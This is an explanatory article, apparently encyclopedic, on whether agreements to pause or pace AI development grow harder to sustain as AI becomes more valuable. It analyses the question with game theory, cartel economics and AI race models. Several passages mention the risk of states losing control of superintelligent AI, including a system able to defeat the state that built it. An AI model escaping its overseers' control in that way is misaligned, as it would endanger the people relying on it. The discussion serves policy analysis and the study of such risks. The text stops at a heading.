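# Does restraint in AI become harder to sustain as AI becomes more valuable?

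## The argument that restraint grows more expensive with time

Restraint in artificial intelligence (AI) means any limit, agreed or voluntary, on developing more capable systems. It can be a pause, which stops capability development for a time, or pacing, which lets capability grow more slowly than it could. People who favour restraint mostly want time to learn how to keep very capable systems under human control before anyone builds them. A long-standing objection is that no agreement on restraint can last, because AI keeps becoming more valuable and the parties give up more each year by holding back.

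Suppose that two states lead the world in AI and agree to a pause. In year one, each gives up little by complying. Both already have some of the most capable systems in existence, their firms are still finding uses for them, and nobody knows exactly what the next generation would have been worth. A state that cheated would gain a lead of only some months, and would need a large, conspicuous data centre to do it. By year ten, chips are cheaper and researchers have found ways to train the same system with less computing power. Each government can list gains in medicine, economic growth and weapons that better AI would probably have produced by now. The leaders who signed the agreement may have left office. If the rival has kept its word, it has not advanced its AI for a decade, so a state that resumed development alone might have no close competitor.

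Set out as premises, the argument runs:

1. Restraint makes each party forgo something valuable.
2. The value forgone grows for as long as restraint lasts.
3. The gain from breaking the agreement grows with it.
4. Penalties for breaking the agreement, and the parties' trust in one another, do not keep up.
5. So breaking the agreement eventually pays, some party breaks it, and the agreement fails.

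### What everyone loses and what one party could win

While every party complies with an agreement to hold back AI, they all forgo its benefits. A cancer drug that AI would have found is part of this forgone value, since both populations go without it. The gain from breaking the agreement is what one party gets by advancing while the others still hold back. It includes advantages such as a lead in cyberwarfare, which is worth having only because the rival lacks it. The argument moves from growth in the forgone value to growth in the gain from breaking the agreement, and this step is easy to miss because both sound like "the value of AI".

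The table gives illustrative payoffs to one of two states. The state gets 10 while both hold back. If both advance, it gains the benefits it had been forgoing, but a shared danger lowers its payoff by 6. If it advances alone, it does so in secret, so it cannot sell what it builds and gains only a strategic lead. The figures for that lead are net of the danger.

| Situation | Waiting cost | Breakout prize | Both hold back | Both advance | It advances alone |
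|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year one | 2 | 3 | 10 | 6 | 13 |
| Year ten, civilian uses have grown | 8 | 3 | 10 | 12 | 13 |
| Year ten, military uses have grown | 2 | 8 | 10 | 6 | 18 |

Growth in civilian uses leaves the reward for cheating unchanged, but each state would now rather both advanced than both held back. With growth in military uses, both states still prefer a pause to a race, by 10 to 6, but the reward for cheating rises from 3 to 8. Real cases will mix the two. A state that advanced openly would gain the drugs and the economic growth as well as the lead, so its temptation to cheat grows with the benefits it gives up by waiting.

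The breakout prize also depends on how far a cheat can get before the others react, which has little to do with how useful AI is. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that good verification would probably make AI agreements more stable, despite the temptation to defect, because a defector would find it harder to build a large lead. But the prize can also grow over time, since computing power keeps growing during a pause and leaves the others less time to respond to a secret advance, as Gan (2026) points out in *Agreements Have a Clock*.

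### How an agreement ends

Defection is any breach by one party, whether secret cheating or open withdrawal. An agreement can also end by joint abandonment, when all the parties drop it because each now prefers having no agreement.

A party that cheats secretly wants the prize for breaking out ahead of the others. It can win that prize only while the others keep complying, so it doesn't want the agreement to collapse. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, gives the example of the Biological Weapons Convention. Boris Yeltsin, as president of Russia, admitted to a violation of the treaty, which remains in force.

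A state that withdraws openly from an agreement gives its rivals warning. The withdrawal clauses in Finke's survey mostly require notice, from three months in the Biological Weapons Convention to two years in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, and the other parties can use that time to restart their own programmes. The departing state may therefore lose much of the advantage of breaking out before it is free to act. It would still regain the benefits it had been forgoing, and it would have any head start it could keep. States sometimes withdraw for reasons unrelated to the other parties. When the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with Russia in 2002, President George W. Bush cited missile attacks by terrorists and "rogue" states, none of them parties to the treaty.

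The parties to an agreement can abandon it together without anyone cheating, since international law lets them end a treaty at any time if all of them consent. Whether they do so depends only on how they weigh the harm of waiting against the safety they think it brings, and that harm need not rise for them to stop. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith makes a rough estimate of when delay is worthwhile. People now die at a rate of about 0.75% a year, and he puts the yearly risk of a civilisation-ending catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1%. Even if safe superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would eliminate both, he estimates that another year of delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of losing control of AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. Carlsmith, who works at the AI developer Anthropic but writes for himself,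 thinks safety research could easily achieve that for some years, though perhaps not for decades. Once researchers have made the easier discoveries, the harm of another year's wait can outweigh the added safety, even if that harm has stayed constant. Ending the agreement at that point would not be a failure, as it would be if the parties ended it out of impatience while the danger remained.

### The games behind the argument

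Those who expect agreements to fail usually have the prisoner's dilemma in mind. In the version told in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and invites each to confess. Whatever the other does, each gets a lighter sentence by confessing, yet if both confess they fare worse than if both had stayed silent. Four payoffs define the game: the temptation *T* for defecting alone, the reward *R* when both cooperate, the punishment *P* when both defect, and the sucker's payoff *S* for cooperating alone. The dilemma exists whenever

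*T* > *R* > *P* > *S*.

The year-one row of the table, with 13, 10 and 6, is a prisoner's dilemma if a state that holds back while its rival advances gets, say, 0. A Nash equilibrium is an outcome in which no player can do better by changing only its own choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is for both to defect. The row in which civilian uses have grown is no longer a dilemma, because both states prefer the race to mutual restraint.

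A different game, the stag hunt, may be a better model. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. Each does best to hunt the stag if he expects the other to do so, and the hare otherwise. The game has two equilibria, one good and one poor, and which one the hunters reach depends on trust. Carlsmith shows how AI competition could be a stag hunt. Suppose that a state which rushes to superintelligence runs a 50% risk of human extinction, that the risk is 60% if its rival gets there first, and that it is 10% if neither rushes. The state has reason to rush if its rival is rushing. But if its rival is holding back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, and winning may well not be worth that.

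Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) assigns payoffs to a similar game. Building advanced AI lowers a side's payoff by 1 and carries a 50% chance of destroying everything, which lowers each side's payoff by 10. If the world survives, a side that built alone takes 10 from the other. A side that expects the other to hold back should therefore hold back too, since building alone is worth −1 on average and holding back is worth 0. A side that expects the other to build should also build, since building is then worth −6 on average and holding back is worth −10.

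With Grace's numbers, if the lone builder's prize rises above 12 units and everything else stays fixed, building alone beats holding back, and the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma. In that case, restraint becomes harder to sustain, as the argument's proponents describe. But if the loss from catastrophe grows in step with the prize, because a richer world has more to lose, the two cancel at a 50% risk, and building alone stays at −1 however large the prize becomes. So a growing prize undermines restraint only if it outgrows the harm the builder expects to bring on itself. Carlsmith adds that a government that does not believe in the danger will race whatever the others do, and would not want a mutual slowdown.

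Both games so far involve a single choice, but parties to an agreement choose again every year, and one that cheats now may lose the others' cooperation later. How much that loss matters to a party depends on its discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 for the weight it puts on the next period relative to this one. At 0.9, a loss of 10 units next year counts as 9 today, and the same loss in ten years counts as about 3.5. Cooperation can survive a standing temptation to cheat if the discounted future losses outweigh the immediate gain. The mathematician John Nash saw this when he commented on the first experiment with the game, in which two players met a hundred times in 1950. Future losses do not deter a party that expects a decisive advantage, a lead so large that its rivals can no longer respond or punish it.

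### Where the argument came from

The idea that competition will defeat any ban on AI is older than the idea that the pressure to abandon restraint grows over time. In *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) argued that each advance in automation had such compelling economic and military advantages that forbidding it would only ensure that someone else got it first. On Vinge's account, a ban would fail from the start, whether or not the pressure grew.

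A commenter in *Should we postpone AGI until we reach safety*, a thread on the forum LessWrong about artificial general intelligence, argued that the longer a postponement lasts, the easier it becomes for someone outside the agreement to build the technology alone. The commenter added that the bonus from breaking the treaty grows as others refrain, and peaks when everyone but the rule-breaker is holding back. Only the first of these effects depends on time. The second depends on how many others comply, so a treaty that everyone joined on its first day would create the largest bonus immediately. Another participant wrote that players have reason to move faster if they think rivals are cheating, and also if they think rivals are not cheating and can therefore be dominated. The reply to the original comment was that the same reasoning would rule out taxes and climate policy, which exist, however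 imperfectly.

Matthew Barnett made an economic version of the argument in a 2023 essay against an indefinite AI pause. He compared breaking an AI ban to becoming a tax haven. Tax havens persist, even though governments broadly agree that they are harmful, because the countries that become havens benefit. A country that broke an AI ban could gain far more, perhaps growing richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade. Enforcement would also get harder over time. The price of computing has halved roughly every two to three years, so even a ban that made hardware about ten times as expensive might lose its effect in a decade, even without better algorithms. Barnett tentatively concluded that only something like a worldwide police state could sustain a pause for more than a few decades.

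The same essay also raises the opposite concern, that a pause might last too long. Germany's moratorium on nuclear power after the Fukushima accident in 2011 was meant to last three months but became part of a permanent phase-out. Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance of open-ended legal limits that would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years. The two concerns are compatible, since domestic politics can entrench a restriction while foreign competition weakens it, but together they undercut any claim that restraint must weaken over time.

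Grace doubts that economic incentives are as strong as this argument requires. American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection kills some 500,000 people a year, and countries have barely pursued human cloning even without a treaty. These cases are good evidence that societies will forgo large benefits for a long time, but weaker evidence that states would give up a chance at a quick lead over their rivals, because neither technology offered one.

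The premise that penalties and trust fail to keep up with AI's growing value is also open to doubt. Carlsmith expects that political will could change dramatically as AI transforms daily life and evidence of its dangers accumulates. If fear of AI grows faster than desire for it, restraint could become easier to sustain over time.

### Why duration matters

Long agreements are fragile even when the temptation to break them stays constant. An agreement with a 5% chance of collapse every year has a 90% chance of lasting two years and a 36% chance of lasting twenty. If the yearly chance of collapse starts at 5% and rises by two percentage points each year, the chance of lasting two years falls only slightly, to 88%, but the chance of lasting twenty falls below 1%. Rising temptation is therefore a serious objection to a twenty-year ban and a minor one to a two-year pause. The collapse of an old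 treaty is also poor evidence that temptation was rising, since most such treaties would eventually collapse under constant temptation.

For AI, the period over which restraint can be sustained may be short. Carlsmith uses a 2024 estimate that the computing needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a rogue project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. A pause would probably slow algorithmic progress by reducing the people and computing devoted to it, though AI systems that do AI research could speed it up. Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition controlling the supply of chips could be reasonably confident of maintaining restraint for at least a few years, but that decades are much more doubtful. He also guesses that the first few years are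 the most valuable for safety research.

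## When growing stakes break a repeated agreement, and when they do not

A party that cheats on an AI agreement gains now but may lose the others' cooperation later. Economists have studied this trade-off most closely in cartels, where each firm can profit by secretly undercutting the agreed price but suffers when its rivals cut theirs. Their algebra shows that a growing temptation to cheat does not by itself break an agreement, because the losses that deter cheating may grow too.

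### The condition for keeping an agreement

Let *c* be what a party gets each year while everyone complies, *d* what it gets in the year it cheats, before the others react, and *p* what it gets in each year after the agreement has collapsed. Normally *d* > *c* > *p*. Let δ be the party's discount factor, and suppose that a single breach ends the agreement for good. A party that always complies gets

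*c* + δ*c* + δ²*c* + … = *c* / (1 − δ).

A party that cheats gets *d* once and *p* from then on:

*d* + δ*p* / (1 − δ).

Complying is at least as good as cheating when the first sum is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to

δ ≥ (*d* − *c*) / (*d* − *p*).

The fraction on the right is the lowest discount factor at which a party will comply. The closer it is to 1, the more patient a party must be to keep the agreement. The top of the fraction, *d* − *c*, is the breakout prize. The deterrent is *c* − *p*, the amount by which mutual restraint beats collapse each year.

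Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) analyse the simplest cartel in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission. Two firms split the profit equally. If one cheats, it takes all the profit for one period, and a price war then leaves both with nothing from then on. Colluding is sustainable if each firm values a euro of profit next period at least half as much as a euro now, whether the total profit is a thousand euros or a billion. The size of AI's value is therefore not by itself a reason to expect an agreement to fail.

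Ivaldi and colleagues stress that retaliation must hurt a cheat enough to deter cheating, and that the others must find it worth carrying out. In an AI agreement, the basic retaliation is to resume development. That threat is credible if each party would rather race than be the only one holding back, as in both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. Harsher penalties, such as a trade embargo, would be a stronger deterrent, but they also hurt the states that impose them and are easier to doubt.

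The table shows how the threshold moves when different payoffs change. The numbers are illustrative.

| What has changed | *c* | *d* | *p* | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Every payoff has doubled | 4 | 6 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Only the payoff to cheating has grown | 2 | 5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| The payoff to cheating has grown further | 2 | 11 | 1 | 0.90 |
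| The payoffs to cheating and after collapse have both grown | 2 | 5 | 1.5 | 0.86 |
| Collapse now pays more than compliance | 2 | 5 | 2.5 | None is high enough |
| Cheating pays more, but collapse is much worse | 2 | 5 | −4 | 0.33 |

### Growth that everyone shares

Suppose that all three payoffs grow at a rate *g* each year. Next year's payoffs then count for δ(1 + *g*) times this year's, instead of δ times, and the condition becomes

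δ(1 + *g*) ≥ (*d* − *c*) / (*d* − *p*).

Growth makes a repeated agreement easier to sustain, as patience does. In the two-firm cartel, growth of 10% a year lowers the discount factor each firm needs to keep to the agreement from 0.5 to about 0.45, while a decline of 20% a year raises it to about 0.63. In the growing market, the gain from cheating rises every year, as pessimists about AI expect, but a firm that cheats today also gives up its share of larger profits later.

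An AI agreement would fit this case if the parties that kept it shared in AI's growing value. Pacing could allow this, since capability would still rise. Even under a pause, *c* would probably grow for some years as firms found new uses for existing systems, but that growth would eventually slow.

Ivaldi and colleagues derive their result for a fixed number of firms, but a growing market may attract new ones. *How Should Cartels React to Entry Triggered by Demand Growth?* treats this as the reason the overall effect of growth on collusion is unclear. Members expect newcomers to reduce their profits whether or not anyone cheats, so they have less to lose from a price war. Similarly, if AI's rising value draws in developers outside an agreement, members may conclude that restraint will fail anyway and that they might as well cheat now. Adding members to a cartel also causes problems, because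 they divide the same profit into smaller shares. This applies less directly to AI, since protecting one country from a dangerous system doesn't leave less protection for another.

### Growth that only a cheat can collect

In the pessimistic case, restraint keeps *c* fixed while *d* grows. If *c* is 2 and *p* is 1, the threshold is 0.5 when *d* is 3, 0.75 when *d* is 5 and 0.9 when *d* is 11. The threshold approaches 1 as *d* grows without limit, so any party that discounts the future at all will eventually prefer to cheat.

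A discount factor of 0.95, which corresponds to an interest rate of about 5%, supports compliance until *d* passes 21. If *d* starts at 3, it reaches 21 in about eleven years at 20% annual growth, or about five years at 50%. But governments may be less patient. A leader who has a one-in-four chance of losing office each year, and who doesn't care what happens afterwards, has an effective discount factor of about 0.71 and would cheat once *d* passed about 4.5. At 20% growth, that takes a little over two years.

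These dates assume that each party expects the agreement to last forever if nobody cheats. If everyone can foresee that cheating will become worthwhile in year eleven, they know the agreement will end then whatever anyone does in year ten, so a party that cheats in year ten has nothing to lose. The parties can foresee that too, so nothing deters them from cheating in year nine, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier year, back to the first. Strictly speaking, then, if growing temptation must eventually destroy an agreement, fully informed and calculating parties could not sustain one at all.

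In practice, nobody would know when the agreement will end. If it has a 10% chance of collapsing each year for reasons outside a party's control, a discount factor of 0.95 effectively falls to 0.86. With a yearly payoff of 2 from mutual compliance (*c*) and 1 after a collapse (*p*), that still supports compliance while the one-time payoff from defecting (*d*) is below about 7.9. Parties can therefore expect an agreement to fail some day and still have good reason to keep it this year, though a firm forecast of when it will fail does more harm than that vague expectation.

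Faster detection can offset a good deal of growth in *d*. The "year" in the condition is the time the others take to discover a breach and respond. If they need only three months, and payoffs accrue evenly through the year, the threshold of 0.75 applies to each quarter, which is equivalent to 0.75⁴, or about 0.32, for a whole year. Even if *d* rises to 11, the yearly threshold is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, so the agreement is easier to sustain than when *d* is 5 and detection takes a full year, which requires 0.75. This holds only if the others can still respond effectively once they discover a breach.

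### When racing starts to look better than waiting

The payoff after collapse can grow too, because parties that stop holding back recover the benefits they gave up by waiting. With the payoffs used earlier for year one (10 for mutual restraint, 13 for secretly advancing alone and 6 for a race), the discount factor needed to sustain restraint is 3/7, or about 0.43.

If civilian uses of AI raise the waiting cost from 2 to 5, a race is worth 9 instead of 6 and the threshold rises to 0.75, even though the breakout prize is still 3. A growing waiting cost can therefore make cheating more likely even when a secret cheater cannot recover any of it, because the cheater has less to fear if the agreement collapses.

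When the waiting cost passes 6, both states would rather race than hold back, and they could jointly abandon the agreement. But cheating may end the agreement before then. States with a discount factor of 0.75 would be tempted to cheat once the payoff from a race exceeded 9, even though both would still prefer mutual restraint until it reached 10.

A growing danger has the opposite effect. If the loss from waiting is 5 but the danger of a race has doubled from 6 to 12, a race yields only 3, and the threshold falls to 0.3, below its starting level. A party that believed the danger was growing in this way would find the agreement easier to keep as AI advanced. Racing rivals may not see the danger this way, since each may hope that the other will bear it.

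### Temporary booms and lasting growth

One of the best-known results about cartels seems to support the view that restraint becomes harder as the stakes grow. Rotemberg and Saloner found that firms are often most tempted to cheat when demand is high (*A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*, 1986; first set out in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms*, 1984). In their model, demand varies at random from one period to the next, and firms observe it before they set their prices. A firm that undercuts the others in a boom immediately captures an unusually large market, but the punishment comes later, when demand will on average be ordinary. Ivaldi and colleagues give a simple example with two firms, where demand is equally likely to be above or below average by the same proportion. The discount factor needed to sustain collusion rises from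 0.5 with constant demand to 0.6 with swings of 50%.

The cartel in this model can survive a boom by lowering the agreed price until undercutting it is no longer worthwhile, then raising it again when demand falls. The firms return to full competition in booms only if their only options are the highest price or no agreement. An AI agreement with an adjustable limit could similarly allow somewhat more development while the temptation to break the agreement is temporarily high.

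Rotemberg and Saloner's result depends on the boom being temporary. They point out that if firms knew future demand would also be high, the threat of losing those profits might be enough to stop them from cheating. Haltiwanger and Harrington (1991), in *The Impact of Cyclical Demand Movements on Collusive Behavior*, let firms' expectations change over the business cycle. In their model, the gain from cheating is still greatest in booms, but firms find it hardest to collude in recessions, when they have less future profit to lose. At the same level of demand, they can sustain a higher price if demand is rising than if it is falling.

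Khan and Strathearn (2018), in *Collusion and Antitrust Filings over the Business Cycle*, restate the mechanism in a model where firms choose how much to produce. With two firms, the one-off gain from cheating is always 9/8 of the extra profit that collusion earns in the same period, because changes in demand affect both by the same proportion. At a given level of demand, the gain from cheating is therefore the same whether demand is rising or falling. But a firm that cheats while demand is rising loses more in the future, because it misses the most profitable years of collusion.

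Later work limits how far this conclusion extends. Bagwell and Staiger (1997), in *Collusion Over the Business Cycle*, found that cartels can sustain higher prices in booms when fast growth tends to continue, and lower prices when slow growth tends to follow. *Collusion with Capacity Constraints over the Business Cycle* shows that the advantage of rising demand can disappear if firms have little spare capacity. Because they cannot flood the market in a price war, their profits during a price war rise with demand, and they lose less by cheating. This is the same effect as a rising *p*. Knittel and Lepore (2006), in *Tacit Collusion in the Presence of Cyclical Demand and Endogenous Capacity Levels*, found a similar reversal when building capacity is expensive enough.

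AI's value looks more like lasting growth than a temporary boom, since most people who study it expect future systems to be worth more than present ones. Lasting growth helps sustain a cartel because the firms that comply collect the growing profits. The parties to an AI pause, however, forgo much of that growth. Their situation is closer to a version of Rotemberg and Saloner's booms that never ends, in which the reward for cheating stays high while the reward for complying hardly changes. Pacing is closer to the cartels of Haltiwanger and Harrington, if slower progress still brings the parties a growing share of AI's benefits.

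AI could also produce temporary booms in the strict sense. Suppose a researcher finds a much cheaper way to train advanced systems, and the monitors need a year to adapt their inspections. Cheating would be unusually profitable for every party during that year, and then conditions would return to normal. An agreement that could survive steady growth might break in that year.

Haltiwanger and Harrington's result also suggests that a pacing agreement may be at greatest risk when its future benefits start to shrink while AI is still very valuable. That could happen once safety researchers have made the easier discoveries. Ivaldi and colleagues say cartels are hardest to sustain at the start of a recession, when demand is high but falling.

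### A breach that ends the game

So far, a cheat has gained for one period and then faced the consequences. With a decisive advantage, it might never face them. Let *q* be the chance that a breach gives the cheat a lead that the others can no longer answer, and *w* what that lead is worth each year afterwards. The cheat's expected payoff in later years is then no longer *p* but

*qw* + (1 − *q*)*p*.

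Suppose *c* = 2, *d* = 3, *p* = 1 and *w* = 10. If *q* is 5%, the expected payoff after cheating is 1.45, and the discount factor needed to sustain the agreement rises from 0.5 to about 0.65. If *q* is more than one in nine, the expected payoff after cheating exceeds 2, and the party will cheat however patient it is. The agreement fails as soon as *q* passes that level, whether or not AI's value is still growing.

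Patience can even make restraint harder to sustain. Suppose a secret programme is expensive at first, so a party that cheats gets only 1 in the first year but expects 3 in every later year, while a party that complies gets 2 every year. A government with a discount factor above 0.5 would cheat, because it values the later gains enough to accept the first-year loss, while a less patient one would comply.

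Research on conflict contains several examples of this reversal. *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?* (Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 1996) models conflict over time and finds that the parties waste more when they value the future more highly, and also when their resources can grow faster. Growth has the opposite effect in a growing cartel, where nobody can use a temporary gain to secure the market for good. *The Dark Side of the Future* draws a similar contrast between players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, who need patience to cooperate, and a declining power, which has more reason to fight now the more it cares about the future.

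Punishment also deters less if one firm may soon dominate the market even without cheating. Ivaldi and colleagues consider a two-firm cartel in which, each period, one firm may make a discovery that drives the other out of business. If the probability of this is 20%, the discount factor needed to sustain collusion rises from 0.5 to about 0.63, and above 50% collusion is impossible. The result is the same if an outsider makes the discovery and replaces both firms, since in either case the firms expect fewer years of shared profit. In AI, a small chance of a breakthrough by someone outside the agreement could likewise weaken compliance inside it.

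Whether a breach could bring a decisive advantage depends heavily on the response window, the time a complying party has to respond to a rival's secret advance before it is too late. If the other parties can detect the breach within that window and catch up, the cheater again gains for one period and then suffers the consequences.

### Promises that a stronger party will not keep

An agreement can also fail because power is shifting between the parties, even if some version of it would benefit both. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) asks why states fight when fighting destroys part of what they are fighting over, so that some peaceful division would leave both better off. In one case he analyses, the weaker state expects to grow stronger. It could promise its rival generous treatment later in return for peace now, but once it is strong it will have no reason to keep the promise.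 The rival may foresee this and attack while it still has the advantage.

Powell gives a general condition for this kind of breakdown. Bargaining fails when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the surplus from peace, which is whatever remains after each side has received as much as it could get by fighting. In a simple case with very patient states, let *f* be the fraction of the benefits that war destroys, and Δ the coming rise in the weaker state's chance of winning. The stronger state attacks if

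Δ > *f* / (1 − *f*).

If war would destroy a fifth of the benefits, the rising state's chance of winning has to increase by more than 25 percentage points to provoke an attack.

In a pause on AI, a state might fear that the balance of power would shift against it if its rival was building up computing power faster or was better placed to resume development when the pause ended. The rival could promise not to exploit its position, but it might not keep that promise later. The first state could then do better by breaking the agreement early, even if it had no complaint about its rival's present conduct. Growth in AI's total value is a different problem, because it need not change the balance of power if both states' prospects improve equally.

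Sudden shifts in power do more damage to an agreement than gradual ones. Powell discusses a model by the political scientist James Fearon in which two states bargain over territory that also gives its owner military strength. Each concession makes the receiving state stronger and leads to further demands. The states still never fight as long as small concessions change power only slightly, because they can keep adjusting the division. Bargaining can break down at a mountain pass or a river, where one more concession causes a jump in military strength. Powell shows that the jump has to be fairly large to cause a breakdown if war remains costly. By analogy, parties to an AI agreement may be able to keep renegotiating as capabilities steadily improve. A system that could suddenly disable a rival's nuclear forces would be much harder to accommodate.

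The advantage of moving first creates a similar problem. A state that keeps talking gives its rival the chance to strike first, which shifts power towards the rival. If fighting would destroy a fifth of the benefits at stake, Powell's condition implies that war follows when striking first rather than second adds more than 25 percentage points to a state's chance of winning. An AI agreement may face the same pressure if each party believes that whoever resumes development first will keep the lead.

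Powell also describes a cost that builds up over time without any shift in power. A state that must spend heavily every year to deter an attack may eventually prefer a war that could remove the threat for good. The parties to a long AI pause would similarly have to pay for inspections and for keeping their programmes ready to restart. If one of them saw no end to this spending, it might take a risk to stop it.

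### Deeper agreements need stronger enforcement

Governments keep most of the treaties they sign, often without much threat of punishment. Some international lawyers and political scientists conclude that enforcement matters little and most breaches come from unclear wording or a lack of capacity to comply, rather than deliberate cheating. If this were true of AI agreements, the growing gain from defection might matter less than it does in the algebra.

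Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, reply that governments choose which treaties to sign. They compare the evidence to a school orchestra that cuts its rehearsals and makes no more mistakes than before, because it has switched to easier music. They argue that many treaties ask states for little more than they would have done anyway. They define a treaty's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would otherwise have done, and deeper treaties need stronger punishments.

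In one model, two countries would each set tariffs of 100% without a treaty. The countries have a discount factor of 0.95, and each responds to a breach by raising its tariffs for a set number of periods. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% needs a punishment of only two periods. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefits of the treaty, so the punishments have to last longer. Even with permanent punishments, the countries cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%, although a deeper cut would make both better off.

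Real treaties give this view some support. According to Downs and colleagues, the SALT II treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50% to 70%, so neither side had much to gain by violating it. When governments made deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also made it easier to punish violations. The deep cuts in nuclear and conventional arms around the end of the Cold War had no enforcement provisions, but Downs and colleagues doubt that these cuts are a fair test, because the Soviet system they restricted was disappearing.

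A fixed limit on AI would become a deeper agreement over time, because its parties would give up more each year under the same terms. Penalties that were ample in the first years might be much too weak by the tenth. The parties could therefore infer little from high early compliance about how well the agreement would hold later.

Downs and colleagues also specify that the penalty must be at least as large as the cheat's potential gain, but need not match the harm done to anyone else. For AI, the penalty would have to grow with the breakout prize. A fine or tariff fixed when the parties signed would not do that, but a penalty that cut a cheat off from the benefits of AI might.

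### When the argument goes through

The condition for a single year can be written so that every payoff changes over time. Cheating pays in year *t* if

*d*ₜ − *c*ₜ > δ(*c*ₜ₊₁ − *p*ₜ₊₁) + δ²(*c*ₜ₊₂ − *p*ₜ₊₂) + …

The left side is what a party gains by breaking the agreement this year. The right side is the total the cheater would lose in later years, counting only years in which the agreement would otherwise have survived, plus any further penalties.

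Suppose the prize and the yearly advantage of restraint over collapse, including penalties, grow at steady rates *h* and *g* respectively. Suppose also that the parties comply at first and that δ(1 + *g*) is below 1, so that the losses from collapse add up to a finite sum. Cheating then eventually becomes worthwhile if *h* is greater than *g*, and never does otherwise. A prize that grows and then levels off breaks the agreement only if it ends up larger than the sum of those losses.

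The argument that rising value must defeat restraint therefore needs all of the following to be true:

1. The parties still prefer mutual restraint to a race.
2. The breakout prize grows faster than the combined value of continued restraint and the penalties for cheating, and goes on doing so until it overtakes them.
3. Monitoring does not improve enough to cancel that growth by shortening the time in which a cheat can profit.
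4. The prize overtakes the losses before restraint has served its purpose.

If a breach offers a good enough chance of a decisive advantage, an agreement can fail without the second of these conditions, even if the stakes do not grow.

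## Models of rivals deciding whether to race to advanced AI

A decisive advantage is worth much less if the race to win it could destroy everyone, including the winner. Cartel theory does not include this danger, since a firm that undercuts its rivals does not risk wiping out the market. Models of AI races include it, but they differ on how much it would deter a party from abandoning restraint.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and each can finish sooner by skimping on safety. Extra teams and greater enmity between them can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. The danger also increases the more the teams know about one another. Each team chooses its precautions only once, so none can respond to what the others do, and a catastrophe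 is no worse for a team than losing to its bitterest enemy. Later models relax these assumptions, which makes restraint more likely.

### A prisoner's dilemma or a game of trust

The usual case for racing is that if we do not build advanced AI, someone worse will. The LessWrong essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that this argument treats AI as a prisoner's dilemma.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the assumptions behind the case for racing and draw the opposite conclusion. That case assumes that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states act rationally to protect their own survival. On those assumptions, they argue, a race exposes each state to three dangers:

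- A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has reason to attack the project before it succeeds.
- A system that could defeat any army could also defeat the state that built it, if that state lost control. Control would be especially hard to keep, because only very rapid progress could produce a decisive advantage. With gradual progress, rivals would keep up.
- Even a controlled system would give the few people in charge of it overwhelming power at home, which could end the democracy that the race was supposed to defend.

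Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. In their example, mutual restraint gives each side 10 and a race gives each side 1. A state that races alone gets 2 and leaves its rival with 0. (Their printed table swaps these last two payoffs, but their definition of the game requires this order.)

If *q* is the probability that the rival is holding back, holding back is worth 10*q* and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*). Holding back is better whenever *q* exceeds 1/9. A state that saw only a 12% chance that its rival was holding back would still hold back, which is why Katzke and Futerman think verification could be far from perfect and still be enough.

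As the payoff to racing alone grew, a state would need more confidence that its rival would hold back, long before the game became a prisoner's dilemma. If that payoff rose from 2 to 8, the state would have to be at least 33% sure of its rival's restraint to choose restraint itself. At 9.5 it would have to be 67% sure, and at 10 it would have no reason to prefer restraint even if it were certain. Inspections that once provided enough reassurance may therefore become inadequate while both states still prefer mutual restraint to every other outcome.

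How much a state must trust its rival before holding back also depends heavily on what it fears. In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States believes that if it builds a superintelligence, it has a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also believes there is a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not, and it regards Chinese dominance as no better than losing control. A government that cares only about its own survival would build, because that is the smaller risk. It would hold back only if it were at least 90% sure that China was holding back too.

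The danger to democracy is the weakest deterrent of the three, because the leaders who decide whether to race may expect to hold the power themselves. But the argument still shows that a large military advantage is not enough to make racing rational, because a technology powerful enough to provide that advantage would also be unusually dangerous to its owner.

Developers' public statements do little to show which game they are playing. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who was asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed. Players in either game would say the same, because the question did not ask whether a developer would hold back when it could safely get ahead of rivals who had stopped.

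*Racing to Ruin* models two firms that advance a dangerous technology until they choose to stop for good. Each suspects that the other may be a type that never stops. In the version where both would rather stop at once, low trust leads to a race that is certain to end in disaster. At intermediate trust, the firms may either stop immediately or race to ruin. At high trust, two rational firms are unlikely to race forever. Detecting more quickly that the other firm has stopped can backfire at intermediate trust, because it encourages each firm to wait for proof that it has.

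### A better chance of winning against a greater risk of catastrophe

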